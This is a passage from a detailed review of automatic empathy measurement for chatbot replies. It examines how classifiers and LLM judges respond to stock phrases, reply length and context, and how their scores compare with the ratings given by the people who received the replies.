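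Ranking replies by weighted score instead of by most probable level can reverse their order. Suppose a third reply, C, has probabilities of 0.3 for level 0, 0.3 for level 1 and 0.4 for level 4. Its most probable level, 4, is higher than reply B's, but its weighted score is 0.475, compared with 0.55 for B. Correcting a model's calibration can also change the order of weighted scores, because it moves probability between levels by different amounts for different replies.

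**Standardising each rater.** Some people give high ratings to almost everything. To correct for this, researchers can subtract a rater's average from each of their ratings and divide by the standard deviation of their ratings:

$$z = \frac{r - \text{rater's average}}{\text{rater's standard deviation}}$$

Standardising each rater's scores keeps that rater's own ratings in order but can change the order of replies that different people rated. A 4 from a generous rater with an average of 4 becomes 0, while a 3 from a strict rater with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 becomes 1, so the reply with the lower original rating now ranks higher. This improves the ranking if the raters saw equally good replies, but makes it worse if the generous rater happened to get better ones.

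Shi and colleagues noticed that people used the rating scale very differently but tended to agree on which reply to a question was more empathetic. They took the median of three to five ratings for each reply and compared the medians. No participant saw more than one reply to the same question, so a reply could get a lower median than another partly because its raters were stricter. Standardising each person's ratings might have reduced this problem if each person had rated enough replies to give a reliable average.

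**Adding several scores.** When software adds empathy to another score, as the coach does, converting the empathy levels can change which reply has the highest total, even if the conversion keeps them in order. Suppose reply A has an empathy level of 2 and a fluency score of 0.2, while reply B has an empathy level of 1 and a fluency score of 0.8. With the original levels, A has the higher total, 2.2 to 1.8. After dividing the levels by 2, B has the higher total, 1.3 to 1.2.

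The equal-steps assumption matters here even for a single choice, because each step in empathy now offsets 0.5 points of fluency. Empathy can also have much more influence on the choice than fluency, even when both scores have the same range and equal weights. Alazraki and colleagues divide fluency by 0.16, the highest value among all their lines, and change negative values to 0. If most candidates had raw values between 0.03 and 0.05, their fluency scores would differ by at most about 0.13, while their empathy scores could differ by a full point.

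## What the classifiers respond to: wording, length and context

A classifier can give the right label for the wrong reason. If most of the sympathetic replies in a dataset contain "I'm sorry", a model can do well just by detecting those words, and a test set from the same source won't reveal the problem. To find out what a model relies on, researchers have to change one thing at a time, such as the reply's length or the message it answers, and see whether the score changes when it should.

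### A model that never sees the message

EPITOME's model receives both the message and the reply, because whether a reply is empathetic depends on what the other person said. Lee and colleagues suspected that the model made little use of the message. Their similarity model, which receives only the reply, had predicted levels with higher accuracy than EPITOME's model on all three components, although its macro-F1 was lower on two of them. They also tried the similarity model on EPITOME's second task, marking the words that justify a rating. It marks a whole sentence if the sentence is similar enough to any phrase that raters highlighted in the training set.

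These are the F1 scores for individual words:

| | Marking nothing | EPITOME's model | Similarity model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 67.0 | 53.6 | 70.3 |
| Interpretations | 54.9 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Explorations | 84.5 | 71.6 | 86.9 |

Lee and colleagues then shortened the list of stored phrases, keeping the ones that test replies had matched most often. For some of the three components, three phrases were enough to equal or beat EPITOME's model. The phrases for emotional reactions were "I know how you feel", "I'm sorry" and "I feel you". For explorations they were "Why?", "What happened?" and "Why do you feel like that?"

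They chose these phrases using the test replies, so they warn that the result may not hold for other data. A bigger reason for caution is that marking nothing at all beats EPITOME's model by 13 points on both emotional reactions and explorations, apparently because most replies have nothing to mark and a blank answer gets full credit for them. The similarity model is only 2 or 3 points better than the blank answer on those two components, and no better on interpretations. The three-phrase result is therefore better evidence that this test is weak than that three phrases can do much. It does support the narrower point that reading the message gave EPITOME's model little visible advantage.

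### Stock phrases in the wrong conversation

A more direct test was to put empathetic phrases where they don't belong. Lee and colleagues took 1,000 conversations from PersonaChat, a collection of everyday chat, and 1,000 from Ubuntu Dialogue, where people get technical help with the Ubuntu operating system. They inserted one of the three phrases for a component into a reply in each conversation and ran EPITOME's model on the result. The table shows how many of each thousand the model labelled empathetic:

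| Inserted phrase | PersonaChat | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions, one of three | 997 | 992 |
| Explorations, one of three | 969 | 994 |
| Interpretations, one of three | 695 | 444 |
| Interpretations, always "I feel the same way" | 990 | 989 |

The results for interpretations are weaker, and one phrase accounts for many of the positives. If each phrase went into about a third of the conversations, "I feel the same way" would have produced about 330 positives in each dataset. The other two phrases, "I know how you feel" and "I understand how you feel", would then have scored positive about 55% of the time in PersonaChat and 17% in Ubuntu. With these two phrases, the model must also have responded to other text, though that could have been the rest of the reply rather than the message.

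EPITOME's data contains very few weak interpretations, which may explain why the two phrases score differently. Under EPITOME's rules, "I understand how you feel" is a weak interpretation because it claims understanding without showing any. A model trained on so few examples may rate such a phrase as "none". "I feel the same way" is closer to describing a shared experience, which counts as strong.

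The test shows that a stock phrase is usually enough to get a positive label, whatever the conversation is about, but not that all of those labels were wrong. "What happened?" is a sensible thing to ask someone whose computer has crashed, and "I'm sorry" is ordinary politeness in technical support. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the model labelled the same replies empathetic before they inserted the phrases. The hundreds of negative results for interpretations show that the model doesn't label every reply as containing an interpretation, but there is no such check for the other two components.

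EPITOME's training data did little to teach the model to use context. The messages come from people seeking support, and many of the replies are sincere attempts to help, so "I'm sorry" nearly always fits. A model would need examples in which the same reply gets different labels after different messages to learn that it sometimes doesn't fit. Lee and colleagues suggest adding items such as "That's terrible, I'm sorry" in answer to "I got promoted!" They also admit that their similarity model would fail on sarcasm and insults, since "What's the matter with you?" looks so much like "What's the matter?"

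This experiment used a 2020 model, and later classifiers could behave differently. When Lahnala and colleagues trained models on EPITOME in 2025, they included the message in the input. They cite the finding that models tend to ignore it, but didn't test whether theirs did. Suh and colleagues' evidence on prompted LLMs is more encouraging. Adding conversational context and examples selected for each case to the prompt made an LLM much better at detecting how much empathy users had perceived, though the examples may account for some of the improvement.

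Two newer benchmarks include the kind of comparison that Lee and colleagues asked for. *AEQ-Bench* (2026), which is for models that process speech, pairs the same user remark with different background situations. It tests whether a chatbot's reply suits the situation, so it tests chatbots more than classifiers. *EMPA* (2026) scores how well chatbots support simulated users, and its creators also designed a check on the scoring. In 251 pairs, they keep the reply the same and change what the user needs. For example, if the new user dislikes analytical conclusions and jargon, an analytical reply should score lower than before. But they mostly chose replies that suited the original user, so random error alone could produce some of the drop. Comparing these pairs with replies scored twice for the same user would show how much.

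### Why longer replies score higher

In the self-attachment coach's data, raters gave lines of two or three sentences higher empathy labels on average than single sentences. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that one sentence usually carries the main message, while the others tend to add politeness, sympathy or compassion. If so, the longer lines received higher labels because they do contain more empathy.

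A classifier trained on these lines could learn that sympathy raises the label, or it could take a shortcut and learn that extra sentences do. Either rule would work for most of the training lines, and for most of the test lines too, since they come from the same source. The rules give different answers for "Find a quiet room. Sit down. Start the exercise.", which has three sentences and no sympathy, and for "I'm so sorry you're going through this", which has plenty of sympathy in one sentence. The classifier's 80% accuracy can't show which rule it learned, but its scores on a few dozen lines like these could.

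*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a more systematic way to separate length from quality, though it tests LLM judges on general answers, not on empathy. One comparison pads an answer with filler, so the longer version is no better. Another removes part of an answer, so the longer version is more complete. A judge that responds to quality will choose the longer version only in the second comparison, while one that responds only to length will choose it in both.

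Three of the five judges in that study preferred the padded answers but also picked the complete answer over the truncated one in most or all cases, so they responded to both length and quality. A Claude model slightly preferred the unpadded answers and picked the complete answer over the truncated one 96% of the time. A researcher could test empathy classifiers the same way, by padding a sympathetic reply with repetition in one version and removing the sentence that shows understanding in another.

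People's ratings can have a length bias too. *EmPO* (2024) compared several models that write empathetic replies. Replies from one of them, Zephyr-7B, averaged 152 characters, while the human-written reference replies averaged 65. The paper reports that a bias towards long replies affected every automated metric and the human ratings, though only some of the human ratings were correlated with length. It therefore included a version of Zephyr told to keep its replies short. If a classifier trained on ratings with this bias favoured longer replies, it would be matching its labels, so testing it against more of the same labels wouldn't reveal the bias.

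Length doesn't explain everything that raters like. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* compared replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support:

| Writer | Average length in words | Average empathy rating |
|---|---|---|
| People with a psychology background | 234 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 4.18 |
| Qwen2.5 | 166 | 4.20 |
| Llama 3.1 | 147 | 4.14 |

Llama's replies were more than a third shorter than the human ones but got higher ratings. The paper attributes this to a formula that language models have learned and that people like. A typical reply restates the problem and validates the person's feelings, then gives advice or information. A simple version of this pattern matched 88% to 92% of the models' replies and 61% of the human ones.

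This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove that the formula caused the higher ratings, because the models' replies could also differ in fluency or tone. A better test would compare human replies that follow the formula with human replies that don't. Empathy scores also depend heavily on the rating scheme. The three models asked questions in only about 1% to 11% of their replies, so most of those well-liked replies would probably get a 0 for explorations under EPITOME.

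Some of the benefit of a longer reply may come from what it contains. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) compared a physician's answer with ChatGPT's for each of 65 medical questions from Reddit. Participants imagined being the patient and rated ChatGPT's answers as more empathetic (3.25 out of 5, compared with 2.60). Separate coders, who didn't know who had written the answers, found more validation and reassurance in ChatGPT's. They also rated the physicians' answers as seeming more rushed (2.42 out of 3, compared with 1.11).

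Seeming unhurried helped predict higher empathy ratings for both kinds of answer. Length may therefore be relevant to empathy, since a reader may reasonably take a very short answer as a sign that the writer didn't spend much time on it. This inference makes less sense when a chatbot wrote the reply, because generating an extra paragraph takes almost no effort.

### A warmth score that ranks "Just OK" above sympathy

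Some automatic scores favour short replies instead. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, introduced SocioT, a set of measures of the social impression a text gives. Its warmth score needs no empathy labels. It uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate whether a text sounds more like something a warm person would say or something a cold person would say:

$$T(s) = \log \frac{\sum_{w \in \text{warm}} P(w + s)}{\sum_{w \in \text{cold}} P(w + s)}$$

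Here *s* is the first 300 characters of the text and *w* is an opening placed before it. The warm openings are "The friend said" and the same phrase with "lover", "mentor" or "idol" in place of "friend". The cold ones use "stranger", "enemy", "examiner" and "dictator". *P* is the probability GPT-2 assigns to the opening followed by the text. The score is 0 if the warm and cold versions are equally probable, and about 0.69 if the warm versions are twice as probable.

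To check the score, Cheng and colleagues had four annotators label 120 texts as warm or cold. The annotators agreed moderately, and texts they labelled warm had higher scores on average. But they were judging warmth rather than empathy, and a text can sound friendly without responding to anybody's feelings.

Shi and colleagues ran the warmth score on eight short replies they had written themselves:

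| Reply | Warmth score |
|---|---|
| "Just OK." | 0.187 |
| "Thank you." | 0.157 |
| "OK." | 0.153 |
| "That sounds really tough." | 0.124 |
| The "tough" reply plus "I am so sorry you are going through this" | 0.122 |
| "Good." | 0.113 |
| "Very Good." | 0.099 |
| The "tough" reply plus the apology and an offer to listen | 0.091 |

The longest and most sympathetic reply scored lowest. Shi and colleagues suggest that length may affect the score more than empathetic phrasing does. Eight replies are too few to establish this, and some don't fit the pattern. "Very Good." scored almost as low as the longest reply, and "Just OK." scored higher than the shorter "OK." In these examples, adding an apology barely changed the score, and adding an offer to listen lowered it. Shi and colleagues' test against human ratings gives much better evidence about length.

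### Choosing between two replies

Shi and colleagues used three replies to each question. GPT-4o wrote an empathetic reply and a colder one with similar practical content, and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote a short neutral one. The team checked automatically that the empathetic reply showed more empathy than the colder one. They then balanced the lengths of those two replies and toned down stock apologies and reassurances, so that an evaluator couldn't succeed just by spotting such phrases.

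People rated each reply separately on a scale of 1 to 5. An evaluator agreed with them if it ranked two replies in the same order as their median ratings.

In one example, someone moving house has a takeaway to eat but has packed all the forks. The empathetic reply expresses understanding of how frustrating this is, suggests chopsticks or asking a neighbour, and tells the person not to be too hard on themselves. The colder reply offers much the same suggestions, and the neutral one gives only a couple of practical tips. The empathetic reply is 49 words long, the colder one 68 and the neutral one 15.

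The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with people, and how well the trained evaluators' scores correlated with human labels on the earlier validation set:

| Evaluator | Validation correlation | Empathetic or short neutral | Matched pairs | Matched, everyday | Matched, checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-level classifier | 0.822 | 90.7% | 60.7% | 53.5% | 75.0% |
| Regression | 0.822 | 97.0% | 58.3% | 53.5% | 68.0% |
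| Regression with contrastive loss | 0.689 | 97.7% | 58.3% | 51.5% | 72.0% |
| The same, with squeezed labels | 0.612 | 85.3% | 55.0% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o as judge | – | 98.7% | 57.2% | 50.3% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | – | 99.7% | 59.7% | 54.5% | 70.0% |
| SocioT warmth score | – | 11.7% | 50.7% | 43.0% | 66.0% |

Nearly every evaluator agrees closely with people when one of the two replies is the short neutral one. On matched pairs, where the replies have similar length and content, the trained classifiers and LLM judges agree with people only 55% to 61% of the time. The best evaluators' overall agreement of about 78% to 80% is an average of these two tests, so it understates their agreement on the first and overstates it on the second.

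The comparison with the neutral reply is also a poor test of empathy, because that reply is much shorter. A program that always chose the longer reply would probably do about as well as the LLM judges. High agreement on this comparison shows that an evaluator can tell a supportive paragraph from a terse answer, but not whether it does so by recognising support or by measuring length.

The warmth score agrees with people's ratings only 11.7% of the time. A score unrelated to those ratings would agree about half the time, so this one must reflect something strongly associated with lower ratings from people. Length, or something that goes with it, is the most likely explanation, because agreement rises to 50.7% when the lengths are similar.

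On matched replies to everyday questions, no evaluator agreed with people more than 54.5% of the time. These questions cover topics like grief, burnout and money worries, so they are closer than arithmetic or trivia to what a supportive chatbot has to handle. All the evaluators did better on the checkable questions, perhaps because a plain calculation seems colder next to a kind remark. The colder reply about the forks opens with "These things happen to everyone", which a rater could easily take as reassurance.

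How much better 54.5% is than guessing depends on how many pairs were tied, because Shi and colleagues counted "near-ties" as disagreements. They don't specify whether this means ties between people's median ratings, between an evaluator's scores or both. Medians of a few whole-number ratings are often equal, especially for replies that differ only slightly.

If a share *t* of the pairs had tied human ratings and counted as disagreements, no evaluator could have got them right:

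$$\text{best possible agreement} = 1 - t, \qquad \text{agreement from guessing} = \frac{1-t}{2}$$

If 30% of pairs were tied, a perfect evaluator would agree with people 70% of the time and one that guessed would agree 35% of the time. Gemini's 54.5% agreement on everyday questions would then mean that it got about 78% of the untied pairs right. If there were no ties, Gemini would be only slightly better than guessing. The five-level classifier matched people on 75% of the checkable pairs, so at most 25% of those could have been tied. By the same reasoning, up to 45.5% of the everyday pairs could have been tied.

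Ties in the evaluators' own scores would hurt the LLM judges most. The judges had to give whole numbers from 1 to 5, so two similar replies could easily both get a 4, while the regression models give continuous scores that would rarely tie exactly. Shi and colleagues suggest that verbosity, fluency or politeness distracts the judges from subtle differences, while a trained classifier has learned a finer boundary. The judges' coarser scale could also explain their results, and the gap between them and the classifier is small anyway. The percentages are consistent with a test of 200 everyday pairs and 100 checkable ones. On 300 pairs, the classifier's 60.7% has a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 66%, which includes both judges' results.

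### When validation and preference disagree

Adding the contrastive loss lowered the regression model's correlation on the validation set, but of the four trained evaluators, this version had the highest overall agreement with people when choosing between replies, at 78.0%. The plain regression model (77.7%) and the five-level classifier (75.7%) tied for the highest correlation, so a developer who chose by correlation would have rejected the version that agreed with people most.

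Correlation depends on scores for thousands of unrelated texts, including essays and single lines of chat, while the preference test checks only whether the two texts in a pair are scored in the right order, which is much closer to the contrastive training objective.

The reversal comes entirely from the comparison with the short neutral reply, where the contrastive version beats the five-level classifier by 7 points. On matched pairs the five-level classifier is slightly ahead, and the version with squeezed labels comes last on every measure. These results are a good reason to test an evaluator on the kind of choice it will have to make, but they don't show that the contrastive version is better at recognising empathy.

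### Replies that are both empathetic and toxic

A classifier that used context perfectly and ignored length could still give a harmful reply a high score, because such replies may have high scores in its training data. Chen, Lau and Frermann (2023), in *The uncivil empathy*, ran two automatic moderation tools on EPITOME's Reddit replies. Google's Perspective API checks for toxic language such as insults and profanity, and OpenAI's moderation tool checks for harmful content, including content about self-harm.

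EPITOME's raters had found some empathy in 2,381 of the replies and none in 700. At least one tool flagged 423 (17.8%) of the empathetic replies and 109 (15.6%) of the unempathetic ones, so the unempathetic replies were no more likely to be flagged. Emotional reactions and explorations had weak negative correlations with some kinds of toxicity, while interpretations had weak positive correlations with most of them.

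EPITOME's rules may help explain the result for interpretations. Describing a similar experience counts as a strong interpretation, so someone who answers a suicidal message by describing their own wish to die could get the top label. Chen and colleagues did find suicidal thoughts in some of the empathetic replies. They also found replies that took sides or shared a personal tragedy without trying to help.

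Many of the flagged replies were less alarming. Profanity was the most common reason for a flag, and people often swear for emphasis or to show solidarity. When Chen and colleagues checked 50 flagged replies by hand, they disagreed with the flag on 12. Some of those 12 described the writer's own suicidal thoughts before arguing against suicide. Like the similarity model, the tools were also limited because they processed only the reply and not the message it answered.

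In a separate check, one of the researchers read 50 replies that had high empathy labels and at least one flag, and judged 88% of them empathetic and 74% toxic. The researcher judged only 26% helpful, meaning that they might improve the person's situation or make them feel less bad. These replies were among the most troubling in the dataset and only one person judged them, so the 26% is not an estimate for empathetic replies in general. The check does show that a reply can express empathy without being useful.

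Developers therefore need to check for harm separately from empathy. The self-attachment coach's developers reviewed the crowd workers' sentences for harm when they collected them. The classifier only chooses among combinations of those sentences, so it can pick a cold or clumsy line, but it is much less likely to show a user something abusive.

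## How the scores compare with what recipients report

To find out whether an empathy score matches how a reply made its recipient feel, researchers need the recipient's own rating. A few studies have collected these ratings and compared them with scores based on the text.

### Users rating their own conversations

Suh and colleagues' SENSE-7 dataset contains 695 conversations between chatbots and 109 employees of a large technology company. Over about four weeks, each participant used one of four chatbots for work tasks, personal problems or anything else they wanted help with. After each conversation, they rated each of the chatbot's replies from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) on overall empathy and on seven aspects of it, such as understanding their feelings, responding appropriately and remembering what they had said.

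Recipients could mark empathy as not applicable, and did so for more than half of the 6,997 replies. A classifier that scores every reply would give those replies an empathy score too.

Longer replies did not get significantly higher or lower ratings, and sympathetic phrases did not always help. One participant told the chatbot that its seven productivity tips were overwhelming. The chatbot apologised and offered three more, and the participant called its empathy "superficial". Another participant wrote about feeling guilty about suing their sister. The chatbot said it was "really sorry to hear" this but couldn't help, and suggested a mental health professional. The participant saw "a 'cry out' for help met with 'I can't help you'", although an EPITOME rater could reasonably find an emotional reaction in that reply.

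Participants often gave credit for details instead. One felt heard because the chatbot remembered that they had been cutting their dog's walks short. *Listening and Mirroring* (2026) reports a similar finding from virtual reality, where people talked to an AI counsellor about personal experiences. Their empathy ratings depended mainly on whether the counsellor responded to what they had said, and much less on whether it copied their body language.

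Some of the reasons for a rating weren't in the conversation. One participant marked replies down for not including videos but had never asked for any, so no classifier could have predicted those lower ratings from the text.

People also differed in how they rated. Suh and colleagues modelled the ratings that participants gave at the end of each conversation, using the chatbot version, the topic, the participant's traits and whether any reply had been poor. These factors explained 29% of the variation. The figure rose to 50% when the model also allowed for each participant's general tendency to rate high or low, so about a fifth of the variation came from stable differences between people that the measured traits did not explain. A classifier that receives only the conversation is unlikely to predict that part.

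Conversations with at least one poor reply got final ratings about 0.66 points lower, after allowing for the other factors. If one of ten replies is rated 2 and the rest are rated 5, the average is 4.7, only 0.3 lower than if all ten were rated 5. Conversations with a poor reply may have been worse in other ways too, but averaging the scores of individual replies could still make a conversation look better than it felt to the recipient.

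### How well a model predicted those ratings

Suh and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o could predict the users' ratings. They used it as an LLM judge, which they call a classifier, with a prompt that defined the seven aspects and the five levels. GPT-4o gave one score to each of the 672 conversations that the team could anonymise. The team treated the average of the user's ratings for the individual replies as the correct score, rounding it to a whole level for some of the measures.

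Users were generous. They rated 314 conversations "very good", 290 "good", 48 "neutral", 15 "poor" and 5 "very poor". These counts make it possible to compare the judge with two methods that ignore the conversation:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Always "very good" | Always "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.7% | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Macro-F1 | 27.2 | 12.7 | 12.1 |
| Within one level | 96.0% | 89.9% | 97.0% |
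| Spearman correlation | 0.369 | 0 | 0 |

The accuracy is hardly better than the majority baseline. The difference of two percentage points amounts to about 13 conversations.

The judge does better on macro-F1, scoring about twice the baseline, because it sometimes labels the less common levels correctly. But a score of 27.2 is still low, and only 20 conversations were rated "poor" or "very poor", so a few answers could change it noticeably.

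The judge was within one level for 96% of the conversations. Always answering "good" would do slightly better, since 97% of the conversations were "neutral", "good" or "very good". Suh and colleagues describe the judge's error tolerance as strong, but the 96% figure gives almost no evidence about whether it can recognise empathy.

The Spearman correlation of 0.369 is the best evidence that the judge learned something from the text. It compares the order of two sets of scores, so the judge can't do well on it just by giving everyone a high score. A correlation of this size means the judge would put two randomly chosen conversations in the right order roughly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This might be useful for comparing averages over hundreds of conversations, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular user felt understood.

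The users' generous ratings make the task harder, because there are few clear failures to detect. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might do better, but it would still lack information about the videos.

### Agreement about groups but not individuals

A group of replies that scores higher for empathy in text analysis can also get higher ratings from people. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) compared supportive replies written by LLMs, human experts and non-experts for people who had experienced verbal harassment. A computational analysis found more empathic language in the LLMs' replies, and a new panel of 431 participants also rated those replies higher on perspective-taking, emotional validation and orientation towards action. The gap was largest for orientation towards action, on which LLMs averaged 5.22 and experts 3.61.

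Agreement of this kind doesn't show that the score works for individual replies. Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Empathy*, tested both. They used 155 conversations about news articles, 96 of them with a chatbot and the rest between two people. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether their partner "had genuine empathy". The researchers compared these ratings with scores from GPT-4o and from three models of EPITOME's kind:

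| Score | Average: humans | Average: chatbots | Correlation: humans | Correlation: chatbots | Correlation: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Interpretations | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.19 | 0.21 |
| Explorations | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.16 | −0.17 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 4.98 | 4.10 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Participants rated their human partners' empathy at 5.42 on average and the chatbots' at 4.04. GPT-4o also rated the humans higher, but its scores for the chatbot conversations had almost no relationship with the participants' ratings.

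Among both human partners and chatbots, those with higher scores for emotional reactions tended to get higher ratings from participants. This correlation disappears when the two groups are combined, because chatbots had higher scores than humans but lower ratings. For interpretations, the correlation is negative among chatbots alone but positive when the groups are combined, because humans had higher scores and higher ratings than chatbots.

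With 96 chatbot conversations, a correlation of 0.19 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.38, so none of the chatbot correlations is clearly different from zero. The setting was also unusual for these models, since nobody was asking for support. "Genuine empathy" is a demanding standard for a chatbot, and because every chatbot message began with the word "Bot", some participants may have rated their beliefs about chatbots rather than what this one wrote.

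### A coaching chatbot with the empathy taken out

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, ran an experiment to see whether users notice differences in a chatbot's empathy. They made three GPT-4o versions of a WhatsApp chatbot that coached inactive people to exercise more. The non-empathetic version was instructed not to express empathy, while the standard version expressed it as GPT-4o normally does. The empathetic version responded to openings for empathy, such as self-criticism, with strategies that healthcare professionals use.

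Participants talked to the chatbot every two days for six weeks. The version changed each week, so anyone who finished had used each of the three versions for two weeks. Different groups started with different versions. Of the 33 people who began, 16 dropped out before trying all three versions, and the researchers excluded 4 others because of incomplete surveys or a setup error, leaving 13 for the main analysis.

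To check that the versions differed, Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 237 conversations on EPITOME's three components. The non-empathetic version scored significantly lower than the other two on all three components. The other two did not differ significantly from each other, so the professional strategies made little detectable difference to Gemini's ratings.

Users' ratings differed much less clearly between versions. In the weekly surveys, the average empathy rating was 4.62 for the non-empathetic version, 4.79 for the standard one and 4.96 for the empathetic one. The differences were not statistically significant, and some participants rated the non-empathetic version as the most empathetic. In exit interviews, many said they hadn't noticed a change. One said they "did not really care about it being empathetic" because the chatbot was there to help with exercise.

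Users may still be able to perceive the difference. Their average ratings put the three versions in the intended order, but each average had a margin of error of about 0.8 points, more than twice the gap between the highest and lowest. A study with 13 people could easily miss a real difference that small.

Li and colleagues argue that empathy helped users even when they didn't notice it. Most direct comparisons don't support this:

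| Average after each conversation | Non-empathetic | Standard | Empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily steps, self-reported | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Intention to follow the advice (1–5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Confidence in being able to (1–5) | 4.22 | 4.26 | 4.13 |
| Usefulness of the advice (1–5) | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |

None of these differences was significant, and the non-empathetic version had the highest averages for intention and usefulness. Step counts rose during the study whichever version people used. Some participants said they exercised because they knew the chatbot would ask about it, which could explain the increase even if empathy had no effect.

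The evidence for a hidden benefit comes mainly from changes over time. Intention and confidence each improved by 0.011 points per day more with the empathetic version than with the non-empathetic version, or nearly half a point over six weeks. These differences (p = 0.031 and p = 0.047) would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes and versions the researchers compared.

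People also seemed less likely to drop out after talking to the empathetic version. Of the 18 people who didn't complete the six weeks, nine had last talked to the non-empathetic version and three to the empathetic one. If each of the three versions had been equally likely to be the last, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

The researchers also found that conversations that scored higher for emotional reactions tended to be rated more useful, with a correlation of 0.25. But the version of the chatbot with the least empathy had the highest average usefulness rating, so the correlation is hard to attribute to empathy. People who were getting on well with the chatbot may have told it more, giving it more to respond to warmly.

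Li and colleagues use a theory of persuasion to explain how unnoticed empathy could work. In this theory, people respond to cues such as a friendly tone without thinking about them. This is plausible, and one participant said the empathetic version made them more receptive to its suggestions, but the trial is too small to show that this happened more generally. The trial does give good evidence that an LLM judge can detect when a chatbot has been instructed to be less empathetic, and that a difference the judge easily detects can matter little to the people using the chatbot.

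### Crowds come closer to recipients than experts do

Li and colleagues chose Gemini as their judge partly because Kumar and colleagues had found that it agreed with experts more closely than crowd workers did. But Kumar and colleagues also found that, in the Perceived Empathy dataset, crowd workers agreed with recipients more closely than experts did. The recipients, who had described their problems, rated the replies they received on the six questions about how a reply makes its recipient feel. Across these questions, the median weighted kappa with the recipients' ratings was 0.33 for crowd workers and 0.11 for experts.

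Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd workers' ratings may be similar to recipients' because both groups inflated their scores, rather than because the crowd judged better. Recipients mostly gave ratings of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps to be polite about a stranger's effort, and crowd workers were also generous.

Rating inflation can explain part of the gap, since the experts' stricter ratings lower their weighted kappa. But it can't explain why the crowd's kappa was above zero. If recipients and crowd workers had both given high ratings regardless of the reply, their kappa would have been about 0, so the crowd must have had some idea of which replies recipients liked.

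A correlation would be a fairer test of the experts, because it ignores differences in strictness. If the experts' ratings correlated with the recipients' ratings as strongly as the crowd's did, inflation would be a good explanation for the gap. If not, the experts were looking for something that recipients cared less about. A kappa of 0.33 is modest in either case, and this comparison used only 50 replies.

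### The same words from a person or a machine

People's ratings of a reply also depend on who they think wrote it. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of recent experiments, reports that people rate AI-written text as more empathetic than human-written text, but rate text as less empathetic when they think an AI wrote it. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* cites a fairly large pooled estimate for the first effect, 0.54 standard deviations from 19 comparisons.

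The second effect limits how closely any text classifier's scores can match what recipients report. If two people receive the same reply and only one believes that a human wrote it, they may feel differently about it, but the classifier gives it the same score in both cases.

The effect of labeling an AI's reply as human seems to depend on the kind of empathy the reply expresses. According to a summary by D3, a research institute at Harvard, the label made almost no difference when the reply focused on understanding the person's situation. Replies that focused on sharing feelings or wanting to help seemed more empathetic when researchers presented them as human.

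Users' accounts fit this result. Almost all the people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) described chatbot empathy as programmed, and most thought it differed from human empathy mainly in sharing feelings and caring. One said a chatbot "can mimic empathy, but it can't actually have empathy for someone else". Some said a person could know this and still find the chatbot comforting.

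An AI label doesn't always cancel out the advantage of the text. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) found that readers preferred AI replies even when they knew who had written them, though these readers were judging replies to other people.

### Rating AI higher but choosing a human

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Participants then chose who would give them empathy by picking a card from a deck labelled "HUMAN" or one labelled "AI", read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it on 7-point scales.

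| Study | Who wrote the human replies | Chose human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (152 adults) | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 (196 students) | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 (195 students) | Selected writers and trained crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |

The ratings are an overall score in the first study and an empathy score in the other two. Better human replies almost closed the gap in ratings, but people still chose a human more often. In a fourth study, 148 people described situations from their own lives and received replies written for them, because imagining an experience such as bereavement is a poor substitute for going through it.

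The preference for humans was mild on average, and in the first study a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. The ratings also cover only the replies that people chose to receive. Someone who picks AI for situations where they expect it to do well will give it higher ratings than someone assigned it at random.

Participants in the study by Liu and colleagues rated chatbots as less empathetic than humans, but they were asked a different question. Wenger and colleagues mostly asked about the reply and how it made people feel, while Liu and colleagues asked whether the partner had genuine empathy. A person can find a reply comforting and also think the chatbot has no genuine empathy, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

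Perceived effort doesn't easily explain why people chose humans, because participants thought more effort had gone into the AI replies. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger says it is unclear whether they really perceived effort or answered as if the AI were a person. Cameron suggests that someone might accept a less empathetic reply from a friend who knew them well. If so, part of what people want from empathy is a relationship with the person giving it, which a score based only on the reply's words doesn't measure.

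### Whose judgement should be the standard

When a classifier's score differs from the recipient's report, Suh et al. and Liu et al. treat the report as the standard, because only the recipient knows what they wanted and how the reply felt. On this view, a classifier that matches experts but not recipients has failed to measure perceived empathy.

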